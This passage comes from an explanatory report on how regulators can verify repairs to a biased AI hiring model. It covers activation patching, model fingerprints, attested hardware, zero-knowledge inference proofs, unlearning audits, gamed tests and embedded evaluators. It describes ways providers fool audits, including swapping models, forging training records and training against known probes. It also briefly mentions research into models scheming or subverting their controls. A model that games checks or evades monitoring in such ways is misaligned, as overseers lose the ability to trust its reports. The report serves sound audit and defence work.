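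Comparing two versions under a fixed protocol might give steadier results, because both would go through the same procedure and some of its quirks might cancel out. The question would also be narrower. Two analysts could disagree about where the model handles ethnicity and still agree that exchanging it no longer changes the scores.

Nobody should assume, without testing, that a patching result would stay the same if the analyst made different choices. The result from Ciaperoni and colleagues held when they repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, but in Mahale's experiment the seeds also made almost no difference, while the analyst's choices did. The medical study needed such choices too. On three larger models, the usual similarity measure selected the last layer, which was uninformative. The researchers switched to another measure, rejected the layer it selected in one model because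 patching there produced broken answers, and fell back on the third-to-last layer in another. A proper trial would use models whose repairs are known to be good or bad, vary all these choices and count how often the verdict changes.

### The optimistic and the sceptical readings

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) makes an ambitious case for internal evidence. It proposes that developers build models from separable parts and keep records that let an auditor trace a decision to the circuits behind it. A regulator could then confirm that a model's decision rules respect anti-discrimination norms, and insurers and buyers could rely on the same evidence. This is mostly a plan for future models, so it offers little to a regulator judging one already on sale. The paper also warns that "explanation theater", or persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny, could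 give auditors false confidence.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) think interpretability can guide real decisions if researchers compare it with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. The hiring edit meets part of that standard, because it succeeded where anti-bias prompts failed. But they concede that verifying the absence of a dangerous mechanism is "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights, and the screening company is claiming that a mechanism is absent.

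Sceptics can point to the emergencies that Qwen represented but failed to report, and to the incompatible statements about GPT-2. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that altering a feature often affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. It adds that several features may seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

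If a translation model's training data contain only male doctors, a unit that responds to doctors may represent the profession or the gender. An analyst cannot tell which without sentences about female doctors or about men who are not doctors. The screening model could mislead an assessor in the same way. If most Tamil speakers in the test set are nurses, the supposed direction for ethnicity may partly encode nursing, and the assessor would learn little about bias from neutralising it.

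The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern claims of different scope. The hiring edit supports a narrow claim about what one representation does in one model on a stated kind of input. The sceptical results count most against broader claims, such as a complete account of how a model decides or an assurance that no part of it uses ethnicity. An authority can reasonably accept a narrow claim if the experiment included a placebo, random directions and the original model for comparison.

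Lee and colleagues would treat an interpretation of a model's internals as a form of evaluation if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An assessor could test whether it is predictive by having the company state in advance how far each score will move, in the original and the modified model, when the representation of ethnicity is exchanged between new pairs of CVs. If the original model's scores don't move as predicted, the company has not found the representation behind the penalty, and steady scores in the modified model would then be no evidence that the penalty is gone.

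## Checking that the evidence is authentic

Comparing an original model with a modified one is pointless if the provider supplied the wrong model, measured a different one or invented its training records. An assessor has to check the identity of both models, the source of the measurements and the provider's account of the training.

### Is the original model the one that had the fault?

A provider can make a repair look better by submitting an "original" model in which the penalty is unusually large and easy to remove, because almost any modified model will look like an improvement on it. The provider may also submit the wrong version by accident.

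The usual safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file that serves as its fingerprint. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, so a provider can hand it over at the start of a dispute without risking its trade secrets. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an ordinary server can hash that in minutes.

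A matching fingerprint proves that a file has not changed since a certain date, but not that employers were using that file before then. To check that they were, the assessor can take applications that employers scored while the fault existed, run them through the sealed model and compare the new scores with the old ones. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently. Old scores from the employers' own records are better evidence than those from the provider's, because the provider cannot edit the employers' records.

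The fingerprint should also cover the model's instructions, its filters and the software that runs it, because a repair can change any of these without changing the weights.

Somebody then has to keep a working copy of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent researchers can repeat a test only if they can still access the same version after newer ones replace it. A sealed copy is a problem when the complaint concerns personal data, because it still contains what the provider must delete. An authority could set a date for destroying the copy and have an independent custodian hold it until then.

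### Is the modified model the one now serving users?

Even if nobody cheats, users may get a different version from the one the assessor tested. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in that time.

Deliberate substitution can be hard to see in averages. Suppose the screening company sends a fifth of applications to the original model, which has a two-point penalty, and the rest to a perfectly repaired one. The average gap is then 0.4 points, within the 0.5-point limit in the strong order.

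A statistical test of identity is the check that needs the fewest resources. The assessor sends the same CVs many times to a sealed copy of the modified model and to the live service, and records how often each system gives each score. The assessor then repeatedly shuffles the labels "sealed" and "live" among the scores. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the real one, the two are probably not the same system. The requests should go through ordinary employers' accounts so that the provider cannot recognise them and route them to the modified model.

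A pass shows only that any difference was too small for the test to detect. An honest provider can also fail, for example because it rounds the weights to save money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes judgments based only on a model's output as unreliable.

Attested hardware is a more direct check. A protected part of the processor fingerprints the weights and software as they load, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The assessor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the sealed copy. The chip otherwise runs the model as usual, so this adds much less computation than a mathematical proof would. But the assessor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key, even though the provider usually has physical control of the machine. Charnock and colleagues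 think that privacy-preserving tools of this kind must become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Protected processors, for instance, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that replaces trust in the hardware with a proof. The provider first commits to a fixed set of weights, which is like publishing a fingerprint of them. It can then send a response with a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that those weights produced the response. The proof is "zero-knowledge" (the "zk" in the name), so it does not reveal the weights.

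FlashProve works on models of a realistic size. Razzaq reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) that it can prove the output of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens per second on a single H100 chip. At that speed, a test with 10,000 pairs of 1,500-token CVs would take about three days on one chip, if the figure covers both the text the model reads and the text it writes. Maverick uses only some of its weights for each token, so a model of the same size that uses all of them would presumably take longer.

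Proving a score adds 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model normally, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). That is too expensive for every job application, but the provider could record every input and score, and an assessor could later choose some at random for proof. Proving one application in a thousand would add roughly 7–10% to the running costs. If 1% of scores came from another model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

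Such a proof shows only which model produced the output. It does not show that the model is fair, or that no filter changed the score afterwards.

### Do the measurements come from that model?

If the provider measures its own model and sends the assessor a file of activations, the assessor has only a table of numbers, with no proof that they came from the submitted model. Representation Unlearning Verification, for example, assumes that they did.

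The assessor can partly check the activations using the weights of the final layer. Multiplying these weights by the activations that enter the layer should reproduce the model's probabilities for each score, so invented activations would probably not match. This check doesn't cover the earlier layers. For those, the assessor can choose a few dozen CVs at random and watch the provider record the activations again.

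It is better for the assessor to run the whole measurement on a copy of the model with the right fingerprint. If the weights cannot leave the provider's premises, attested hardware could run a program that both sides have inspected and sign the results together with the fingerprints of the program and the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a related arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on a model without copying it. This protects the weights, but without attestation the assessor still depends on the provider's computers to return genuine results.

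### Was the claimed training carried out?

Suppose the screening company says it retrained its model without certain biased decisions. It can support the claim with the training settings, copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, and records of the data in the order it used them. The assessor picks some intervals, repeats the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and checks whether the resulting weights match the copy saved at the end.

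Replaying 5% of the intervals takes about 5% of the compute used in the original training. That is practical for a short repair but not for months of pre-training on tens of thousands of chips. Sampling can also miss small frauds. If 1% of the intervals are false, replaying 20 chosen at random has only an 18% chance of including a false one.

A deeper problem is that different data can produce the same training step, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) shows. Each step changes the model's weights by the average of the changes computed from a batch of examples. Suppose Anna's record would raise a weight by 4, and the two other records in her batch would raise it by 0 and 2, for an average of 2. Three other people's records that would raise it by 1, 2 and 3 have the same average, so the same step could have happened without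 Anna's record.

A forger using a real batch has to match a huge number of weights, so the match can only be approximate. But the assessor must tolerate small differences because chips round differently. A provider that trained on Anna's data could therefore write a record that leaves her out and leads to practically the same weights. It could then leave the model unchanged and claim to have removed her data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove unlearning from the weights alone, because the same weights can arise with or without the data. An auditor can instead check the procedure that the provider ran.

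Replaying the training exactly, on the same chips and with fixed software, would make the evidence much harder to forge. The provider could also send fingerprints of each batch and each saved copy to a third party during training. That would stop it from rewriting the record after a complaint, although it could still have lied at the time.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the provider ran a stated training program on data with a certain fingerprint. FlashProve only covers running a model, and training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token. If someone built an equally efficient proof of training, one H100 would take about three days to prove a repair on 10 million tokens and more than 8,000 years to prove pre-training on 10 trillion. Proofs of training are therefore much more plausible for repairs than for the original model. The assessor would also have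 to inspect the data behind the fingerprint, because a proof that Anna's file was absent does not rule out a copy under another name.

Authentic records would strengthen the screening company's sworn account of how it made the repair, but not its claim that the penalty is gone.

### Evidence of deletion can reveal what was deleted

Outsiders can try to test a deletion without the provider's records, but membership inference gives weak and confounded results on language models, as Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh note in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (2026). They want providers to be able to produce the evidence themselves. Their measure compares the probabilities that the original model, $p_0$, and the modified model, $p_u$, give to each token of an answer:

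$$G = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \bigl[\log p_0(y_t) - \log p_u(y_t)\bigr]$$

Here $A$ is the set of token positions in the answer and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The formula omits the question and the preceding tokens, which both models also see. If $G$ is large for the deleted data and near zero for everything else, the provider can show that the model changed where it was supposed to. The audit score is the chance that a random deleted item has a larger gap than a random retained one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

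The evidence can expose the person who asked for the deletion. If a chatbot answers questions about most people normally but is evasive about one, a user can guess that this person was in the training data and asked to be removed. Anyone who can query the model from both before and after the deletion can learn more, and may be able to reconstruct the deleted text. An assessor who holds both versions therefore has to guard them as carefully as the original data.

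Tiwary and colleagues respond by giving the auditor and the public different access. The first stage, GapWiden, trains the modified model until the average gap reaches 6 on deleted data, where the original model assigns each token about 400 times the probability, while keeping the gap near zero on retained data. The second stage, GapVeil, hides this difference from users. The original model drafts each answer, and the system measures the draft's gap. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and the original model writes another without the words that raised the gap.

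Tests of GapVeil covered eleven unlearning methods, mostly on facts about invented authors. Without GapVeil, an outsider comparing a deleted item with an ordinary one could pick out the deleted one 60–87% of the time, depending on the unlearning method. With GapVeil, the range was 61–65%, so the worst leaks became much smaller but outsiders still did better than guessing. In one set of tests with invented authors, the score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep rose from 0.63 to 0.96. On news articles it fell from 0.57 to 0.38, because the deleted and retained texts overlapped and the system rejected many correct answers.

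More fundamentally, the method is weak proof of a deep change because the original model still writes the answers and the modified one only detects forbidden drafts. The system is in effect an output filter with an elaborate trigger, and an authority that had ordered deletion would have good reason to reject it. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that someone with the weights of either model might use the engineered gap to extract the deleted data, so the method is unsafe for models whose weights are published.

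### When a provider trains for the test

GapWiden also shows that a measure can easily improve without the repair it is supposed to indicate. The provider trains the model on the same quantity it uses to calculate the audit score. In one test, GapWiden raised the score for gradient ascent, one of the eleven methods, from 0.62 to 1.00. Before this extra training, a high score would have been some evidence that the unlearning had changed the model in the right place, but afterwards it is mostly evidence that GapWiden worked.

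The same can happen with any internal test that the provider knows in advance, such as a particular probe for ethnicity. Xue and colleagues warn that people can cheat existing methods of verifying unlearning and pass without removing the data.

A company can spoil a test even without training on it, by testing several versions of a repair and choosing one that passes. Suppose it makes ten versions, all bad, and the test wrongly passes 5% of bad repairs. If the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes, and the company may sincerely believe that version is good.

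The assessor can do three things about this:

- **Keep some tests undisclosed.** Besides the CVs, the assessor can keep the choice of layers and the trained probes secret. If the assessor gives the provider a fingerprint of the secret material at the start, the provider can later confirm that nobody changed the test after seeing the results.
- **Run the measurements independently.** The provider's staff can explain how the model works, but they should not choose the inputs, train the probes or decide which results to submit. The assessor should also ask how many versions of the repair the provider tried.
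- **Use measures that are unlikely to fail together.** A probe, a relearning test and an exchange of representations between CVs make different assumptions. Four similarity scores computed from the same activations add much less.

Tiwary and colleagues give a good example of the last point. GradDiff scored a perfect 1.0 when they used the gap in log-probabilities or either of two standard measures of the distance between probability distributions. All three compare the same pair of distributions, so their agreement is unsurprising. The score fell to 0 when they used entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is. A score of 0 means perfect separation in the opposite direction, rather than no separation. The assessor would have to find out why the direction reversed before counting the result for or against the repair.

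### Three levels of access

What an assessor can check depends on the access the provider gives. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The last column applies these levels to tests of a repair.

| Level | Access to the model | Information, for example | Tests of a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, versions from during training, filters switched on or off | Instructions, safeguards, topics excluded from the training data | New situations, wordings and languages |
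| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and probabilities of output tokens | How the provider ran its own tests | Relearning tests, probability gaps |
| AL3 | Also full access to activations and gradients, and training towards any goal the evaluator sets | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data | Probes, activation patching |

The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and the third allows more. Actual evaluations have been much shorter. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

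Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the Code of Practice and AL2 clearly feasible for the companies. They describe AL3 as more experimental because no outside evaluator had yet piloted such access on a closed model. The European Commission's powers extend to the weights, so they go beyond usual practice at the start of 2026.

Giving evaluators more access makes them less likely to miss a fault but makes a leak more damaging. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, logs of everything evaluators do, and working through an interface so that the weights stay on the provider's servers. None of the three access levels includes proof that the tested model is the one in use. An assessor with AL3 access could run excellent probes on the wrong model, so an authority should also ask for that proof.

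### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Tlaie and Farrell wrote in 2025 that on-site evaluation was the preferred format but not yet feasible. By late 2026, two of the leading companies had begun trying it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting "employee-like" access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

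A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

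NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also says the arrangement falls short of the promise. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable because readers could otherwise take a report that it found nothing to mean that it had looked everywhere.

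An embedded assessor could help establish whether the claimed training took place, which is the hardest authenticity question. Someone who watches a repair can see which data the company used, how many attempts failed and which version it released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of the final version miss problems from earlier in development. However, the current pilots mainly concern misalignment and other severe risks, and companies are unlikely to host a team for every biased hiring tool.

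### What METR learned from unpublished material

Even before it had staff inside Anthropic, METR found that the company's unpublished evidence could change its assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined part of the company's August risk report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

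The reviewers had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an assessor with only the public report would have thought. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review was still fairly light and relied solely on a document that Anthropic had written. The withheld examples are credible partly because they reflect badly on the company, but an internal report could also leave out things that its writers overlooked or preferred not to mention.

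METR published two further documents on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) used private data to check Anthropic's claims about AI speeding up its research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report had described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate for that indicator, but it made the threshold sound further away than it was.

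The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, out of concern that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it. An authority with legal powers of access could ask Anthropic for the missing evidence.

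## Weighing the evidence and deciding

After testing, an authority has to decide which claims the results support, how far to trust them and what to do if they are not enough. Each of the four properties of a deep change needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that can refute it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Equal scores on new occupations, clues, languages and tasks | A kind of application on which the penalty reliably returns | Questions and answers |
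| Durability | Equal scores after a stated amount of retraining | The penalty returns after training on data that contain no penalty | Fine-tuning of a copy |
| Internal change | Exchanging the representation of ethnicity moves the original model's scores but not the modified model's | The exchange still moves the modified model's scores, while random changes of the same size do not | Activations of both models, and the means to alter them |
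| Retraining equivalence | Verified records of training from new weights without the data, or a close match with a retrained model on every agreed test | The removed material is easier to recover than from a retrained model | Training records and data, or a retrained model |

Internal evidence is better at rejecting claims than at confirming them. If swapping the model's internal representation of ethnicity between two CVs still changes the modified model's scores, the model still uses ethnicity. If the scores stay the same, the model may have stopped using it, or may now encode it where the assessor didn't look. A probe can also refute the claim that the modified model is equivalent to a retrained one, by recovering more information from the modified model. If it recovers the same amount from both, a better probe might still find a difference. For claims about how broad or durable the change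 is, internal measurements can only suggest where to test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the same training data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so training records alone can't establish how a model behaves. The paper therefore regards querying the finished model as the minimum for a meaningful audit.

### How often a test is wrong

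Suppose a test accepts 95% of genuine repairs and 5% of sham ones. Providers submit 1,000 repairs, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are shams. The test accepts 855 genuine repairs and 5 shams, so only 5 of 860 acceptances (0.6%) are wrong. It rejects 95 shams and 45 genuine repairs, so 45 of 140 rejections, almost a third, go to honest providers. A pass is much more reliable than a fail because genuine repairs are nine times as common as shams.

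If $g$ is the share of submissions that are genuine, and the test accepts a share $a$ of genuine repairs and $b$ of shams, the share of shams among the acceptances is

$$\frac{(1-g)\,b}{(1-g)\,b + g\,a}$$

If half the submissions were genuine, 5% of the same test's acceptances would be wrong. For an authority that tests only companies it already distrusts, the share of wrong acceptances may be closer to 5%.

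The result also changes if providers learn to pass the test, for example by training against a probe they know about. If half the shams pass, 50 of the 905 acceptances are shams, or 5.5%. The authority would see only that the acceptance rate had risen from 86% to 90.5%, which it could easily mistake for better compliance.

Letting rejected providers try again helps the honest ones but also lets more shams through. If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it passes about 43 of the 45 genuine repairs that the first test rejected, along with about 5 more shams.

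Nobody has measured these error rates for repairs to hiring models. Any measured rates would apply only to one fixed procedure, because analysts who make different reasonable choices can reach different verdicts on the same model.

### Tests that share a weakness

An authority might require several tests to catch more shams. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) recommends judging such a rule by both how trustworthy its passes are and how many good models it rejects. In the paper's model, every extra required pass makes acceptances more trustworthy, so an authority that considered only trustworthiness would keep adding tests. With four independent tests like the one above, hardly any shams would pass, but only 733 of the 900 genuine repairs would.

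If two tests err independently, requiring providers to pass both reduces the expected number of accepted shams from 5 to 0.25. But if 4 of the 100 shams exploit a weakness that both tests share, those 4 will pass however many tests with that weakness the authority adds, while the number of honest providers it rejects may keep growing.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent checks $n$ correlated ones are worth:

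$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the checks, from 0 for none to 1 for checks that always agree. The paper cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent votes.

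A shared assumption can have the same effect as a shared flaw in the tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of ten papers that each find evidence that an AI system is not secretly scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, anyone who treats them as independent will be too confident that the system is not scheming.

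In the screening case, a probe, a similarity measure and an exchange of representations could all depend on the same CVs and the same direction for ethnicity. If that direction partly encodes nursing, all three could be wrong for the same reason. A relearning test doesn't need the direction, so a matching result from it adds more evidence than agreement among the other three.

### Who should have to prove what

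In a statistical test, the assessor starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares this presumption to the burden of proof in law. The authority has to prove a fault if the assessor presumes that a model complies, but the opposite presumption requires the provider to prove compliance.

Suppose the order allows an average gap of 0.5 points, and a small test finds a gap of 0.25, plus or minus 0.4. Under a presumption of compliance, the model passes because the test hasn't shown that the gap exceeds the limit. Under a presumption of fault, it fails because the gap could be as large as 0.65. Testing four times as many CVs would reduce the margin of error to about 0.2. If the measured gap stayed the same, the model would then pass under either presumption, because the upper end of the range would be 0.45.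 A provider therefore has a reason to supply more data only if it bears the burden of proof.

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a bias audit of automated hiring tools within a year of their use. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not state what the auditor should presume. If auditors presume compliance, employers gain by releasing as little data as possible. It is also wrong to require a significant result in that case, because a test can reject the presumption of compliance but can never confirm it.

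The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the provider is that the provider holds the evidence. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe how companies can demand a justification for access that nobody can give without already having access. They reviewed 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and found that courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In one of the exceptions, a New Jersey court noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven validation studies offered as proof that the program worked.

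Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. This seems right for breadth, because an assessor who has enough computing power and can ask unlimited questions may need nothing else. A claim of internal change is different, because two models can give the same answers but compute them differently.

The argument against putting the whole burden of proof on the provider is that nobody can prove that no trace of ethnicity affects any score, so even an honest company would fail. A fair division is for the authority to prove the original fault and define the tests, and for the provider to prove that its repair passes them. The provider should also have to prove any stronger claim it makes, such as that the fault is "gone at the root".

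The AI Act is roughly similar. *Article 21*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to give an authority, on reasoned request, all the information and documentation necessary to demonstrate conformity. This duty applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027.

### The screening company's file

Suppose the screening company responds to the strong order by handing over sealed copies of both models, the training records for its repair and a sworn account of how it fine-tuned the model on 60,000 pairs of CVs. It also lets the assessor alter the models' activations on its premises, which a national authority might not be able to demand. The sealed copy of the original model reproduces the scores in employers' old records, so the comparison starts from the right model. The table gives invented results, in points.

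| Test | Original model | Modified model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap over 10,000 pairs | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Largest gap in any occupation | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Average gap after fine-tuning on 200 decisions | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average gap after fine-tuning on 2,000 decisions | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shift when ethnicity is exchanged in every layer | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Shift when ethnicity is exchanged only after layer 20 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

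The modified model also passes the tests for damage, and the margins of error on the five good results lie within the limits.

The last row conflicts with the rest. In the original model, the penalty is already in place by layer 20, so exchanging ethnicity after that changes little. In the modified model, the same exchange moves the scores by 1.4 points, so the later layers must be responding to ethnicity. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning trained them to add back the points that the earlier layers take off. Exchanging ethnicity in every layer cannot reveal this.

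Before relying on this result, the assessor checks whether something other than the repair could explain it. Random changes of the same size to the activations move the scores by only 0.1 points. In a placebo copy trained only on changes of layout, the exchange after layer 20 moves them by 0.2 points. The effect therefore comes from this particular repair, not from disturbing the activations or from fine-tuning in general.

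A model with a compensating layer would pass all five of the other tests, so those passes do not outweigh this failure. The claim of internal change is false, even though most employers would never notice.

The finding also gives the assessor a reason to look for applications on which the compensation fails. The assessor tries a dozen unusual kinds and finds a gap of 1.7 points on very short CVs from apprenticeship applicants, which the original test plan did not cover. One of a dozen searches could turn up a large gap by chance, so the assessor writes 400 new pairs of this kind. The gap on these is 1.6 points, with a margin of 0.3, so the repair is also narrower than the company claimed.

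### Options when the proof falls short

A model can fail a test even if the repair worked. *The Price of Correlated Tests* notes, about release rules, that the cause of a failure may be too little data or overly cautious statistics. In such a case the authority should order more testing before it orders another repair. The screening company's problem is real, so the authority has to choose a remedy.

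Conditional approval with monitoring suits a repair that passes all the important tests but whose explanation is doubtful. Article 79 does not mention conditional approval, but an authority can get a similar result by restricting a system to the uses for which it passed testing. The conditions need an end date, or the provider has little reason to finish the repair.

The authority could instead accept a filter while acknowledging that it is a surface repair. This is reasonable if the provider controls the system and the filter catches the fault reliably. The provider must then stop claiming that it has changed the model, and the authority must retest the filter whenever the model or the applications change.

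Retraining makes sense if the fault comes from data the provider should never have used, or if several lighter repairs have failed. The provider may have to take the system off the market during retraining, and the new model needs the same tests as one repaired any other way.

Complete withdrawal is right when the remaining harm is severe, when no restriction would contain it, or when the provider refuses the access needed to check a serious danger. For a hiring tool, the authority should also consider what employers would use instead. People reading the applications may be more biased than the repaired model, and their bias may never have been measured.

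In this case, the authority rejects the company's claim that the underlying cause is gone. It accepts that the repair works for the 40 tested occupations and survives training on up to 2,000 unbiased decisions. The company may keep selling the tool for those occupations, but not for apprenticeships, and employers may not retrain their copies beyond the tested amount. The company must tell employers that the model still computes a penalty and then compensates for it. It has six months to submit a repair that passes every test, or the authority will take the tool off the market.

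The restriction would be provisional. Under Article 79 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the national authority must report the restriction to the Commission and the other member states, along with the company's arguments. If none of them objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified.

The decision would be stricter if the weights were public, because anyone could disable the compensating layers. It would be more lenient if the order had asked only for equal scores, because the company could then have closed the apprenticeship gap by any method that worked.

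### How often to inspect

After a decision like this, the authority has to choose how often to inspect again. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game between a provider that must delete personal data from a model and an assessor that checks the deletion.

The provider chooses how thoroughly to unlearn. The variable $\epsilon$ is 0 for complete removal and grows as the removal becomes weaker. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, especially when the provider has to delete a large share of the data. The assessor chooses the number of inspections, $m$, and presumes that the deletion succeeded. A single failed inspection is enough for a fine and an order to unlearn properly. Leaving out false alarms, the chance of detecting weak removal is

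$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1 - e^{-m\epsilon}$$

If each inspection costs $c$ and the fine is $p$, the assessor's best response to a given $\epsilon$ is

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{p\,\epsilon}{c}$$

as long as $p\epsilon$ is greater than $c$. Otherwise, inspecting costs more than it brings in.

Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of an inspection. If $\epsilon = 0.1$, the assessor should carry out about 6.9 inspections on average and will detect the violation half the time. If removal is much weaker, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, about 4.6 inspections are enough to detect it 90% of the time.

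The paper's main result is that when there are many deletion requests and fines are high, a further rise in requests can make it best for the assessor to inspect less. The provider responds to the extra requests by unlearning less thoroughly, which makes the violation easier to detect. When requests are few or fines are low, the assessor should inspect more as requests rise. Lin and colleagues also find that raising an already high fine improves deletion very little.

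The paper then compares secret inspection plans with announced ones. Announcing the number of inspections always raises the assessor's payoff, which combines fines, inspection costs and the thoroughness of deletion. But if the assessor gives enough weight to fines minus inspection costs, it announces fewer inspections than it would carry out under a secret plan, and the provider deletes less thoroughly. An assessor that cares mainly about deletion would announce at least as many inspections as it would carry out under a secret plan.

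The numbers are unsuitable for setting a real inspection schedule. The model treats inspections as independent, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the same AI model may share errors. It also assumes that the assessor has the best possible test and knows how much accuracy the provider loses by unlearning. The main analysis ignores false alarms, which matter when one failure is decisive. If each inspection wrongly fails 5% of honest providers, seven independent inspections would fail about 30% of them. The experiments used a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 weights. The paper's comparison with enforcement in the EU and China shows only a loose fit.

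It still seems right that an authority should set the number of inspections by how easily it can detect a violation, and not only by how many complaints it receives. For the screening company, it could announce a minimum of four inspections a year and keep the test CVs secret. The company would then know that cheating was risky, but not what to train for.

### Checking again after updates

An approval covers the version that the assessor tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. They would combine periodic reviews with checks after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. Their proposal concerns the companies with the most advanced models, but the principle works for a hiring tool too. The extent of the new checks should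 depend on what the screening company changes:

- After a change to the instructions or filters, the assessor repeats the output tests on the whole system, and a smaller version of the internal test because instructions affect activations.
- After further training, the assessor repeats the output, relearning and internal tests against the same sealed original.
- If the company replaces the underlying model, the assessor starts again, because the old findings about layers and representations no longer apply.
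- If employers use the tool for a new purpose, such as promotions, the assessor needs new kinds of test cases, and the company may need a new conformity assessment.

Many updates will stay within the order's limits but still change how the tool behaves. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose a rule for deciding which of these a provider should disclose. The provider chooses a set of measurements, $m$, and calculates how far they have moved since approval. It tells users about update $i$ if

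$$\Delta\bigl(m(t_0),\, m(t_i)\bigr) > \theta$$

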